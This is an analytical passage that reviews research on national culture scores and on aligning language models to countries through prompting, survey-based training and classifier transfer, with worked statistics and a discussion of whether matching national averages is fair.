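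The finding that other groupings add almost nothing is less decisive, because it depends on counting nation first. Many languages and religions are concentrated in a few countries. When nation is counted first, any variation it shares with language is attributed to nation, and only the remainder is attributed to language. Counting language first would give it a larger share.

#### Changing the groups

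The choice of region can also hide differences. Van Pinxteren gives the example of a country with two ethnic groups spread evenly over two administrative regions. Both regions will match the national average no matter how different the two groups are.

He therefore repeated the African test with ethnic and language groups, using the Afrobarometer, a 2014-2015 survey of 35 African countries. He included groups with at least 50 respondents and weighted their answers for age and gender. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered with others from their own country. In the five countries both studies covered, 87% of regions and 63% of ethnic and language groups did so.

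Countries varied widely in how much their groups clustered together. All nine groups in Botswana fell into the same cluster. In Zambia, six of the nine regions had clustered together in the earlier study, but the four language groups all fell into different clusters. No more than three of Uganda's 14 groups shared a cluster. A national average may therefore summarize Botswana's communities reasonably well but Uganda's poorly.

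The comparison is imperfect. The Afrobarometer mostly covers democracy and government, so van Pinxteren had to select 32 questions that correlated at least weakly with published cultural dimensions. Some of the smaller groups could also have scattered by chance. But people's views of government probably depend on the government they have, which should have made national clusters more likely.

A single score for a large country can also leave out differences between its regions. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analyses 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The regions' averages differed along a dimension much like individualism between countries, and this dimension was related to wealth in a similar way.

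### New evidence from 2026

Three recent studies compare country with other facts about a person, and they seem at first to disagree.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to 47 questions about values and opinions. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and scored how closely each person agreed with each model. Agreement on one question was

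1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of possible answers),

and a person's overall score was the average across the questions that all the models had answered.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in people's agreement with a model, depending on the model. That was at least about as much as 15 personal characteristics explained together, including education, income, religion, age and occupation. Country and those characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so more than half the variation remained unexplained for every model.

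Differences in population make-up explained little of the gaps between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample so that all had a similar mix of the 15 characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, and the two countries' different mix of people accounts for little of that difference. This supports the idea that nations have an influence of their own.

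These percentages are much higher than Hofstede's 4.2%, but they concern people's agreement with a model rather than their values. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6, although they hold opposite views. The score also averages dozens of answers, which removes much of the noise that lowers the percentage for single questions.

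The results also depended on which questions were used. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions from Schwartz's values questionnaire, which describe a person and ask how similar the respondent is. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and two of the three Mistral models, country explained much less, both in absolute terms and compared with the personal characteristics. The full set of questions includes opinions on subjects such as homosexuality, which probably reflect national politics and media more than abstract values do.

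Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, make a stronger case that country matters. Using World Values Survey data from 59 countries, they compared groups that differed in only one characteristic, such as young, well-educated women in two countries. They then measured how far the groups' answers diverged, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The average divergence was 0.478 for country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender.

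Many of the groups may have been tiny. In one example from the paper, the answers of a group of young Ethiopians split 62.5% to 37.5%, which is possible with as few as eight people. Small groups differ by chance even if their populations agree, and this inflates all five figures. Country's real lead is probably larger than the measured one, though some of it may come from translation and response styles, which also differ between countries.

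National value scores describe differences between groups, and individuals can be hard to tell apart even when their groups differ clearly. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B say yes to a question. Two people chosen at random, one from each country, will give the same answer 48% of the time, differ in the expected direction 36% of the time, and differ in the opposite direction 16% of the time.

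The third study, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It compared demographic groups within each culture, using traits such as age, gender, region and ethnicity. On Schwartz's questionnaire, groups within the same culture differed by 0.306 on average, not far below the average difference of 0.354 between cultures.

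Country may stand out less here than in Jian and colleagues' data for two reasons. First, the four countries are in the same part of the world, and China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history, whereas a sample of 59 countries includes much greater contrasts. Second, the demographic groups were smaller than the national samples, so chance exaggerated the differences between the groups. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the mean answers of two random groups of 30 people from the same population would differ by about 0.2 on average, compared with about 0.09 for two groups of 150. Chance cannot fully explain the differences, though, because random subsets that Yao and colleagues drew from each national sample resembled the full sample more closely than the demographic groups did.

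A developer choosing between Japanese and Korean averages may therefore gain little more than one choosing between averages for older and younger Koreans. When countries differ as much as Sweden and Ethiopia, a person's country is likely to be a better single clue to their values than their age.

### The anthropological objection

Many anthropologists have a more basic objection to all these comparisons: they consider disagreement within a country part of its culture, whereas the formula for the between-country share treats it as what remains after accounting for culture. In their view, people interpret and argue over shared meanings in particular situations rather than carrying a fixed quantity of their nation's values, so a more accurate average would not meet the objection.

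AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, apply this view to 20 tests of how AI handles culture. They criticise six for using nation as a stand-in for culture, including BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, and CDEval, the set of questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. Another, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Six tests also treat the majority's judgment as the correct answer, which implies that anyone who disagrees with the majority is wrong about their own culture.

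Taras and colleagues argue from history that nations are political creations, shaped by colonisation, migration and trade. They give the example of Nigeria, which Britain formed in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience, and note that older ethnic traditions there often outweigh national institutions.

AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the nation as "one layer among many", alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties, and use it where it is relevant, for example to follow a country's regulations. They also recommend comparing how people use an idea such as authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. Their critique is qualitative, and they do not estimate how many errors national labels cause. The clustering studies suggest that the nation often matters a lot, at least for survey answers.

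Some measurements support the part of their argument about situations. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that guided their answers to realistic dilemmas. On questions about law, rights and social justice, people gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction. On questions about their own life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. The researchers also used each person's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a dilemma. These predictions were correct about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people's own survey answers barely predict which value they will put first in a particular situation, the average of their compatriots' answers is unlikely to predict it better.

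## Correcting systems with national scores: methods and results

A national score is a weak guide to an individual applicant, but using it could still make a system fairer on average. Researchers have tried several ways of using national data. Some name a country in a language model's instructions, while others train the model on a country's survey answers or use the scores to predict where a classifier will fail. The interview bonus is simple enough to work out on paper.

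### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person from a named country would. It needs no scores as input, because the model draws on what it has learned about the country. Researchers use national scores only to evaluate the answers.

Tao and colleagues put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five GPT models a second time, telling each model that it was an average human being born and living in, say, Jordan. They then checked whether the new answers were closer to the country's real position than the model's default answers had been. For GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, this was true of 71% to 81% of countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but the results for single countries varied enormously:

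| | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance when told the country |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to Finland's, so almost any change would have moved them further away. That doesn't explain Taiwan, where the model's answers started far from the national ones and moved further away. A developer who turned on cultural prompting for everyone would have brought the model's answers much closer to Jordanians' but moved them away from Finns'.

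These models are now old. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download, using the instruction "You are a citizen of" followed by the country. They also had software search for a better instruction. One language model proposed wordings, and the program kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey positions. The search used 80% of the countries and the test used the other 20%, in rotation, so that each country served as a test case once. These are the average distances for four of the models, with the search method that did best overall:

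| | No country named | "You are a citizen of..." | Instruction found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, and the search usually helped further, though Llama 3.3 did worse with it than with the plain instruction. Testing on unseen countries is a sensible precaution, but the test uses the same ten questions, and the models make mostly the same error on those countries. By default, all five models lean further towards self-expression than most countries do. An instruction that in effect told a model to be less permissive would therefore bring its answers closer to those of most unseen countries without using any knowledge of them. Eren and colleagues warn that moving a model closer to a country on the map may not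 make its behaviour appropriate in a conversation or a document.

Small improvements for single countries are especially doubtful, because Nguyen and Ahmad shifted a model's answers a long way just by changing the tone of the prompt. GPT-4o's average gain of 0.85 is unlikely to be noise, since it covers 107 countries and ten wordings, but a gain of 0.3 for one country with one wording could easily be.

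#### Hofstede's questionnaire

Tests from December 2025 that used a different questionnaire gave more mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model filled it in 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. They turned the answers into scores on the six dimensions and added up the differences from the published scores.

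Across the eight models, naming the country reduced the total difference by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. For France, the average gap between a model's score and the published score rose from 27 to 31 points per dimension. Every model told to be French scored closer to the United States than to France. Llama 3.1 moved further from the published scores for five of the six countries.

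The French result may be partly due to the constant in Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown chose the constant for each dimension so that the midpoint of the models' results was 50. Suppose France's published score on some dimension is 70, the United States' is 40, and a model answering as a French person scores 50. The model looks more American than French. With a constant 15 points higher, it would have scored 65 and looked French. A safer test would subtract the model's score as an American from its score as a French person, which cancels the constant, and compare the result with the published difference between the two countries.

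A disagreement between a model and the national scores also does not always mean that the model is wrong. The models gave Japan low masculinity scores even when told to answer as Japanese people, whereas Hofstede's table gives Japan 95. But Minkov's later survey found little support for masculinity as a coherent dimension, so a model that reproduced the table's figure would not necessarily describe Japan better.

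In a companion study of the United States and China, Luther and Brown found that naming China in an English prompt reduced six models' total distance from China's scores by 30%. Asking in Chinese without naming the country reduced it by 15%. With every method, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models remained an average of more than 20 points per dimension from China's scores. Naming the United States in English made the match with American scores 4% worse, probably because most of the models already matched them closely, as GPT-4o did with Finland's scores before its match got worse.

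#### Everyday norms

A map position summarises only ten answers, on subjects that social scientists have discussed for decades. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested models' knowledge of more ordinary matters. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict each society's average rating for all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

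The models underestimated the differences between societies, with a spread in their estimates only 43% to 49% as large as in the survey. Their estimates also matched the survey weakly on which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about national differences in what counts as vulgar.

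Together, these figures show how little a named country can contribute. Take the survey's spread between societies as 1. If a model's estimates have a spread of 0.47, correlate with the survey at 0.27 and are right on average, their error variance is

1 + 0.47² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.47 = 0.97.

Giving every society the same average rating would leave an error variance of 1, so the model's country-specific estimates reduce the typical error by less than 2%. Stretching those estimates to the right spread would raise the error variance to 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 1.46, because it would magnify their errors along with the accurate information. The calculation averages over all 150 combinations, so naming the country would help more on the subjects where the models' estimates are most accurate.

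Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models in the local language for 16 societies, which raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were useful to compare because people there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

Another drawback of cultural prompting in a chatbot is that the instruction applies to every conversation, including those where culture is irrelevant, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet. *CoCoA* (2026) compared prompts that give the model a cultural persona with the training method the paper is named after, which is meant to make a model adapt only when the context calls for it. When the text contained a cultural cue, the persona did not make a small Llama model choose culturally appropriate items more often, with scores of 36.2 with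 the persona and 36.4 without it. When there was no cue and neither item should have had an advantage, the persona pushed the model towards the local one.

### Training on survey answers

A developer can instead train the answers into the model. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) did this with just 50 questions from the World Values Survey. They had GPT-4 reword each question several times, then trained copies of GPT-3.5, for about $6 each, to give the average answer of a particular culture. For example, they trained the Arabic copy to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, and the English copy to disagree. The researchers defined nine cultures by language, so the "Arabic" answer was an average for Jordan and Iraq, and the "Spanish" one for Mexico and Argentina.

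The trained copies of GPT-3.5 beat the original model by 8.1% on average across 59 datasets from outside the survey, mostly posts to be classified as offensive, hateful or similar. This is surprising because the 50 survey questions contain nothing about which words are insults in Korean.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, looked for the cause by repeating the training on newer small models and giving them the same kind of test. A version of Llama 3.1 with no prior training in following instructions improved from 23.8 to 27.2 on a 100-point accuracy measure, while a version already trained to follow instructions fell from 30.0 to 28.0. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the question, and the share fell from 21% to 11% in the instruction-trained version. A model can score higher by answering in the required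 form more often, without learning anything about a culture.

A better test is to try each trained copy on every culture's posts. If training had taught each copy its culture, the Korean copy would do best on Korean posts. For the instruction-following Llama, the copy trained on a given culture scored on average only 76% as high as the best copy for that culture. Training also affected unrelated knowledge. The average score on a general test of facts fell from 45.4 to 42.8, and ranged from 40.1 for the Portuguese copy to 46.1 for the Greek one.

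Adding short descriptions of etiquette in particular situations raised the score from 76% to 89%, which suggests that examples of behaviour teach a model more than survey answers do. A low score on this measure indicates failure, but a high score does not prove success, because ten identical copies with no cultural differences would score 100%. So the 92% that a Qwen model achieved with survey answers alone may mean that its copies were distinct or that they were nearly the same.

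Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), in *CulturePark*, tried to create richer training data from the surveys. Two copies of a language model discussed survey questions, one playing an English speaker and the other a person from another culture, with instructions to stay consistent with the real survey answers. Filtering left 41,000 examples for eight cultures. GPT-3.5 models trained on these examples beat GPT-4 at content moderation for five of the eight cultures.

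The team also graded the models on Hofstede's questionnaire and found them closer to the published scores than GPT-4 was. But they had chosen the formulas' constants to anchor the models' answers to Hofstede's old data, and a well-chosen constant brings any set of answers closer. In a third test, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either a trained model or GPT-4, then filled in Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam. Those who used the trained models were an average distance of 176 from the published scores, compared with 216 for those who used GPT-4. Each culture had only four learners, two for each kind of model, so one quick learner could decide a comparison. Learners also scored well by reproducing a national average, which is an odd way to measure understanding of a culture.

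### The circularity problem

An evaluation is circular when the same survey supplies both the training target and the correct answers. The model may then get a perfect score for reproducing the survey's mistakes.

Suppose the true average for country B on some value is 50, but a poor translation makes the survey report 60. A developer trains one model until it scores 60 and leaves another at 52. The first model matches the survey exactly and the second misses it by 8 points, even though the first is 10 points from the true average and the second is only 2 points away. More training on the same survey can't reveal the mistake, and neither can testing the models against answers from more people who were given the same translation.

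For *LKValues*, a project on Sri Lankan values, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) ran an online survey with 205 valid responses and kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. Those values determined both the training data, about 150,000 examples drawn from news stories, and the categories of the 1,000-question test. Two small Qwen models improved after training that also included general Sinhala examples. The improvement shows that the models learned the list and got better at Sinhala, but it can't show that the list accurately describes Sri Lankan values.

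With 205 respondents, the 95% margin of error for a value near the cut-off is about 7 percentage points, even if the sample is random, so a value that 53% endorsed in the survey could be a minority view in the country. Even if the 53% figure is exact, the training examples all support the value and leave out the 47% who did not endorse it.

#### New questions from the same survey

Researchers can reduce the circularity by training on some questions and testing on others. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) also used separate sets of questions, but without any training. They turned a real respondent's answers to the ten map questions into a short description of a person, then had a language model answer 35 other World Values Survey questions as that person. They averaged over many such personas to get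 an estimate for the country.

The study tested personas built from individual people's answers, using 12 models and ten countries. Most of the countries were at the edges of the cultural map. In most cases, the personas predicted national averages better than naming the country did, and the improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise predict poorly. Adding the person's nationality to these answers made only a modest difference.

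The comparison favoured the personas, which contained real answers from Ghanaians, while the competing prompt contained only the word "Ghana". Some of the test questions are also closely related to the map questions. For example, a person's view of abortion strongly predicts their view of divorce, and how important God is in their life strongly predicts how important religion is to them. If people in a country tend to choose extreme answers, they do so on both sets of questions, so the test still shares some of the survey's errors.

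Abels and colleagues also corrected a side effect, which is that simulated people agree with one another too much. Flattening the model's probabilities gives more variety but drags the average towards the middle of the scale. If *p* is the model's probability for an answer with value *r*, they therefore made the new probability proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*),

where *T* controls the flattening and *β* brings the average back to where it was. They chose *T* using the other questions each time, and the spread of answers came much closer to the human one. The method describes populations, and they warn that it does not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

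#### A different survey

PLURAL goes further by testing its models on a different survey from the one used to train them. Agarwal and colleagues started with 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and kept only questions about what people ought to do. For each respondent and group of related questions, a language model wrote five realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. For each of five countries, the researchers then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model to prefer the fitting replies.

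The researchers evaluated the models against GLOBE, the survey of middle managers. The models replied to 900 dilemmas, a second model rated each reply from 1 to 7 on one of GLOBE's nine dimensions, and the researchers compared the average ratings with each country's published scores. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

Two simpler methods did much worse. Telling the model which country the user was from reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried putting the country's nine GLOBE scores in the instructions, the most direct form of the look-up remedy. Although the model was given the numbers it would be graded on, it often did no better than with no information about the country. A larger model might make better use of the numbers, but a score of 5.2 for "power distance" is little help to any model in deciding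 what to tell someone who disagrees with her manager.

GLOBE used different questions and respondents from the World Values Survey, so a translation error in that survey would not improve the grade. But the comparison still assumes that a 4 from a model rating a reply means the same as a 4 from managers describing their society. The trained copies also differed from one another much less than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the GLOBE profiles, compared with 30% under a different training method.

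Because the Indian and Japanese copies are similar, some of the improvement could come from moving away from the original model's general leaning. Suppose the original model scores 5 on a dimension where India scores 3.5 and Japan 4. If training moves both copies to 4, the error falls from 1.5 to 0.5 for India and from 1 to 0 for Japan, although the copies are identical. Grading each copy against the other country's scores would show how much of the improvement comes from this general shift.

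Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared replies from the trained and original models and chose the trained model's as more typical of their country 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. The comparison used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' ratings differed most, so users would see a smaller difference in everyday use.

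#### From answers to behaviour

The best reply to the charge of circularity is evidence that a model's behaviour changes in ways the survey didn't cover. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained several open models to rate one of Schwartz's ten values higher or lower while leaving the others alone. The models' answers to unseen survey questions changed, and so did their responses on some tests of behaviour. Training on survey answers can therefore change more than how a model answers surveys. How much the training carried over depended strongly on the model, the value and the wording of the training examples, so a developer would have to check each case.

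Models' actions often depart from their stated values even before retraining. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), the highest rate of agreement between the two was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. A developer who sees only that a model's answers match a survey better therefore has no evidence that its advice has changed.

### Predicting where a classifier will work

National scores can also help to choose training data. A company that wants to detect offensive posts in Turkish but has few labelled examples could train on posts from another country. Trying every country's posts takes time, so Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) tested in *Cultural Compass* whether Hofstede scores could predict which would work best.

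The study used nine datasets of posts, each from a different country and with annotators whose nationality was known. It trained a classifier on each dataset (the source) and tested it on each of the other eight (the targets). The results for these 72 pairs showed which sources worked best for each target. The study then tested whether a second program could predict that ranking from features of each pair, such as the similarity of the two languages and, for each of the six Hofstede dimensions, the source country's score divided by the target country's.

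The researchers scored the predicted top three sources on a scale where 100 is perfect. Adding the Hofstede ratios to three existing sets of language and data features had these effects:

| Existing features | Without Hofstede ratios | With them |
|---|---|---|
| LangRank | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| MTVEC | 51.7 | 70.3 |
| Colex2Lang | 57.8 | 73.3 |

In the best set-up, the program found all three top sources for four targets and two of the three for another three, for a total of at least 18 correct out of 27. Random picks would average about 10. The ratios were much less useful for predicting how well grammatical analysis transfers between languages, scoring 34.5 on their own compared with 58.1 for grammatical features. This is what one would expect if the national scores capture something about values.

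The evidence is encouraging but limited. There were only nine targets, and the 18 correct picks came from the best of many feature combinations. Each country supplied only one dataset. The German one labelled hate speech and the Chinese one labelled offensive language more broadly, so six scores that identify a country also identify its dataset's labelling rules. Still, Lee and colleagues separately found that people from culturally distant countries agree less about hate speech, which is consistent with these results.

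#### Ratios of scores with an arbitrary zero

Dividing one Hofstede score by another is a mistake, because the scale has no natural zero. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, have a different ratio. The constant in Hofstede's scores shifts their zero, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

The choice of constant can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one pair of countries scores 20 and 10, and another pair scores 60 and 40. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the first pair looks more different. Adding 30 to every score changes nothing about the people, but the ratios become 50/40 = 1.25 and 90/70 = 1.29, so the second pair looks more different. The differences, 10 and 20 points, stay the same. Ratios also treat the two directions unequally, since going from 40 to 80 gives 2 and going from 80 to 40 gives 0.5. If the target country scores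 0, the ratio is undefined.

The damage to this study is probably limited. For any one target, the program divides every candidate's score by the same number, so the candidates stay in the same order whatever the constant. The constant matters when the program applies a rule learned from one target to another, such as "prefer sources with a ratio below 1.3", because it affects which pairs satisfy the rule. Zhou and colleagues could check this by adding 30 to every score and running the program again, or avoid the problem by using differences instead of ratios. Until then, their results support the idea that the scores contain useful information about transfer, but not any particular weight or cut-off based on the ratios.

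### Working out the interview bonus

The interview scorer rewards self-promotion, so let

score = merit + 0.5 × style,

where *style* measures how much an applicant promotes herself and has no bearing on the job. Half the applicants come from country A and half from country B. Style has a variance of 1 across all of them, and the between-country share is 20%, which is on the high side for a value. The two countries' average styles are then +√0.20 and −√0.20, or +0.447 and −0.447.

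Applicants from A therefore score 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.447 more on average than equally good applicants from B. Giving everyone from B a bonus of 0.447 closes this gap. If style follows a normal distribution in each country, an applicant from A would outscore an equally good one from B 76% of the time before the bonus and 50% of the time after it. This is a substantial improvement for anyone who cares about the average treatment of the two groups.

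The bonus does much less for the accuracy of individual scores. Style adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of the scores, all of it error. The bonus removes only the between-country part, which is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The other 0.20 comes from differences among people in the same country, who all receive the same bonus or none. If the between-country share is 5%, the correct bonus is 0.224 and 95% of the error remains.

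| Correction | Error variance with a 20% share | Error variance with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exactly the right bonus for B | 0.20 | 0.2375 |
| Half the reward for style | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| No reward for style | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the reward for style from 0.5 to 0.447 would reduce the error as much as the perfect bonus does in the first column, and the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's nationality. Shy applicants from A would benefit too, and boastful ones from B would lose an advantage that the bonus increases.

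The table also overstates the benefit of the bonus, because it assumes that the engineer knows the average style in each country. A published individualism score is only a rough substitute. In Hofstede and McCrae's data, individualism accounted for 39% of the differences between countries in extraversion. If it predicted interview style equally well, the best bonus based on individualism would on average remove 39% of the 0.05, leaving an error variance of about 0.23.

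A bonus of the wrong size can cancel the benefit. If the engineer gives B twice the correct bonus, B's applicants are as far ahead as they were behind, and the error variance returns to 0.25. If the engineer uses a dimension that implies the opposite correction and deducts 0.447 from B, the gap doubles and the error variance rises to 0.40. This mistake is realistic because Japan's individualism and masculinity scores imply opposite conclusions about modesty.

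An engineer also cannot find the right size for the bonus by comparing the two countries' average scores, unless average merit is the same in both groups of applicants. If the applicants from B are better qualified, a bonus that only makes the averages equal would be too small. A trial task could measure the difference in merit, but an employer who has those results can use them to assess applicants directly, without a bonus.

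### Finding a tilt and choosing where to test

National scores are more useful for examining a system than for correcting its results. A tilt is a pattern across all of a system's outputs, so developers can compare it with a population average without guessing any individual's values. They can use the lean towards self-expression, for example, to decide which answers to check, but not how much to change them.

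The scores can also help an employer with a limited budget decide where to run trial tasks or collect local labels first. The evidence from offensive posts suggests that starting with countries far from the source of the training data works better than picking countries at random. Errors in the scores do less harm here than when the employer uses them to add a bonus to applicants' scores. If the table exaggerates the distance to Japan, the employer runs an unnecessary test there instead of hiring the wrong people.

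A short distance between two countries' scores is not a good reason to skip a test. People in countries with similar scores on six broad dimensions can still disagree about a particular gesture, joke or way of answering a question, and an interview scorer reacts to these details.

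## Whether matching a national average is fair

An employer can use national scores to decide where to test a system without treating the scores as a target. Matching the system to the scores goes further, because it makes the average person in a country the standard for everyone there. Even if the scores gave every country's true average on every value, people could still disagree about whether a system that matched them was fair.

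### The case for a national standard

An unadjusted model isn't neutral. A Jordanian who uses GPT-4o without adjustment gets advice from a model whose survey answers are close to Finland's. If some population's values have to be the default, those of the user's own country seem fairer than those of another. This is a sound criticism of the current default, but matching the national average isn't the only alternative. A developer could also ask the user about her views or have the model describe several positions.

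Defenders can add that people have a claim not to be judged by foreign norms. This is most convincing for conventions such as eye contact, where neither habit is better and local people at least know the local one. But each applicant holds this claim, not the country. A Japanese applicant could make it against a foreign-trained scorer that penalized her for politely looking away, and an outspoken Japanese applicant could make it against a Japanese-trained scorer that penalized her for immodesty.

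National averages are also public, so anyone can compare a chatbot's answers with the World Values Survey, whereas outsiders can't check a company's private judgment about what suits Jordan. But other standards can be public too. An employer could publish a rule that modest and boastful accounts of the same work must get the same score, and outsiders could test the scorer against it.

### Dissenters, minorities and migrants

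A system that follows the national average favours the majority's view. Suppose 70% of people in a country think parents should have the final say over a marriage, and 30% disagree. A chatbot that always gives the majority's advice gives three in ten users advice they reject. The best defence of this approach is that any default would contradict some users, and a foreign chatbot that gave the minority's advice would contradict seven in ten.

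Counting users in this way assumes that unwelcome advice harms everyone equally, but it may harm dissenters more. A dissenter may have asked the chatbot because nobody around her would take her side, whereas someone who shares the majority's view will hear it from relatives and neighbours whatever the chatbot advises.

Language models already seem to give dissenters in some countries less support. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models short scenes in which a character's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a dinner guest in India wants to start while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. The models favored the preference over the custom more often in Western English-speaking and Latin American countries than in South Asia, East Asia or the Middle East. A small Llama 3.1 model's five most permissive settings included Australia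 and Brazil, and its five strictest included Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia.

The models' answers may reflect real differences in how strictly people enforce customs, or they may reflect stereotypes. Either way, a Bangladeshi who wants to depart from custom gets less support than an Australian who wants the same. If the differences are real, a developer who matches a model to national norms would produce this result on purpose.

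Migrants pose another problem, because the table doesn't show which of their countries should count. For the loan study in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao and colleagues needed country scores for 388 participants. They used the country of residence for most people and the country of birth for 23 whose residence was missing. Afghanistan has no scores, so they averaged those of its neighbours. Such rules matter little in a study, but in a hiring decision, a woman born in Nigeria who has lived in Germany for twenty years could pass or fail depending on which country the engineer chose.

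### What people value and how a system should treat them

Even a value that most people in a country share may be a bad guide to how a system should treat them. Suppose that 80% of people in a country say that men have a stronger claim than women to scarce jobs. A hiring system that matched this view would score women lower. The survey would be accurate, but the belief's popularity would not justify turning a qualified woman away. Similarly, a developer who moved a system towards a less tolerant country on the Inglehart-Welzel map would partly move it towards disapproval of homosexuality.

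Defenders of a national standard can ask whose idea of equality should override the majority's. If it is the developer's, people are again subject to foreign norms. This is a good reason for developers to be cautious about correcting opinions they dislike. It is a weaker reason to match the majority, because the objection to foreign norms rests on the principle that people should not have to live by norms they reject. A gay man can use the same principle to object to the majority's norms in his own country. Someone who gives up the principle can still defend the majority's norms, but can no longer use it to object to foreign ones.

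A more modest proposal is to match local averages on manners but not on rights. A chatbot could be as blunt or as formal as local people expect, while a hiring system would treat women equally everywhere. This seems workable, but the developer needs some other standard to separate manners from rights, because the scores don't distinguish them. A high power distance score could describe a country where employees address the boss formally, or one where they are afraid to contradict the boss about a safety fault.

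### Guarded answers

Where a government or a family punishes dissent, people have good reason to hide their views from an interviewer. Suppose 40% of a country's people think divorce is acceptable, but half of them won't admit it. A survey would show 20%, and a developer who matched the system to that figure would build the effect of the punishment into it.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same question with the sensitive statement added to the list. If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has revealed their own view. But the method needs large samples, and the published national scores come from direct questions.

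Guarded answers can still be useful information. A user who is about to criticise a religious leader online may need to know what people around her will tolerate in public. An assistant can warn her of the danger without treating the local view as correct.

### How much people agree about their own norms

The case for a national standard is stronger if people in a country agree about what its norms require. Borah and colleagues tested for such agreement by showing some of their scenes to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person judged seven scenes from a pool of 63, with each scene set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. They said whether they would follow the custom or the character's preference themselves, and which of the two most people would consider appropriate.

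The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who picked the more popular option. Agreement was lowest for scenes set in the participants' own country and highest for nearby countries. A country's norms can therefore appear more settled in outsiders' answers than in those of its own people. For example, a developer in California who asked Americans about Indian table manners might find more agreement than if they had asked Indians.

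Borah and colleagues see this as a sign of real disagreement within cultures. They also cite research showing that people notice more variety in their own group and have simpler pictures of others. In addition, the instructions identified one option as following the local expectation. Foreigners who knew nothing about the country had little else to base their answers on, which would make them agree with one another.

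Part of the result could also be an artefact of group size if the own-country groups were larger. If people choose at random, the more popular option gets 75% of the votes on average in a group of three but only 62% in a group of ten.

Some results support using country. The country where a scene took place was the best predictor of whether people followed the custom, and the participant's country also mattered, while age and gender had no significant effect. But each scene was set in only one country, so a difference between customs, such as tipping and gift-giving, could be mistaken for a difference between countries.
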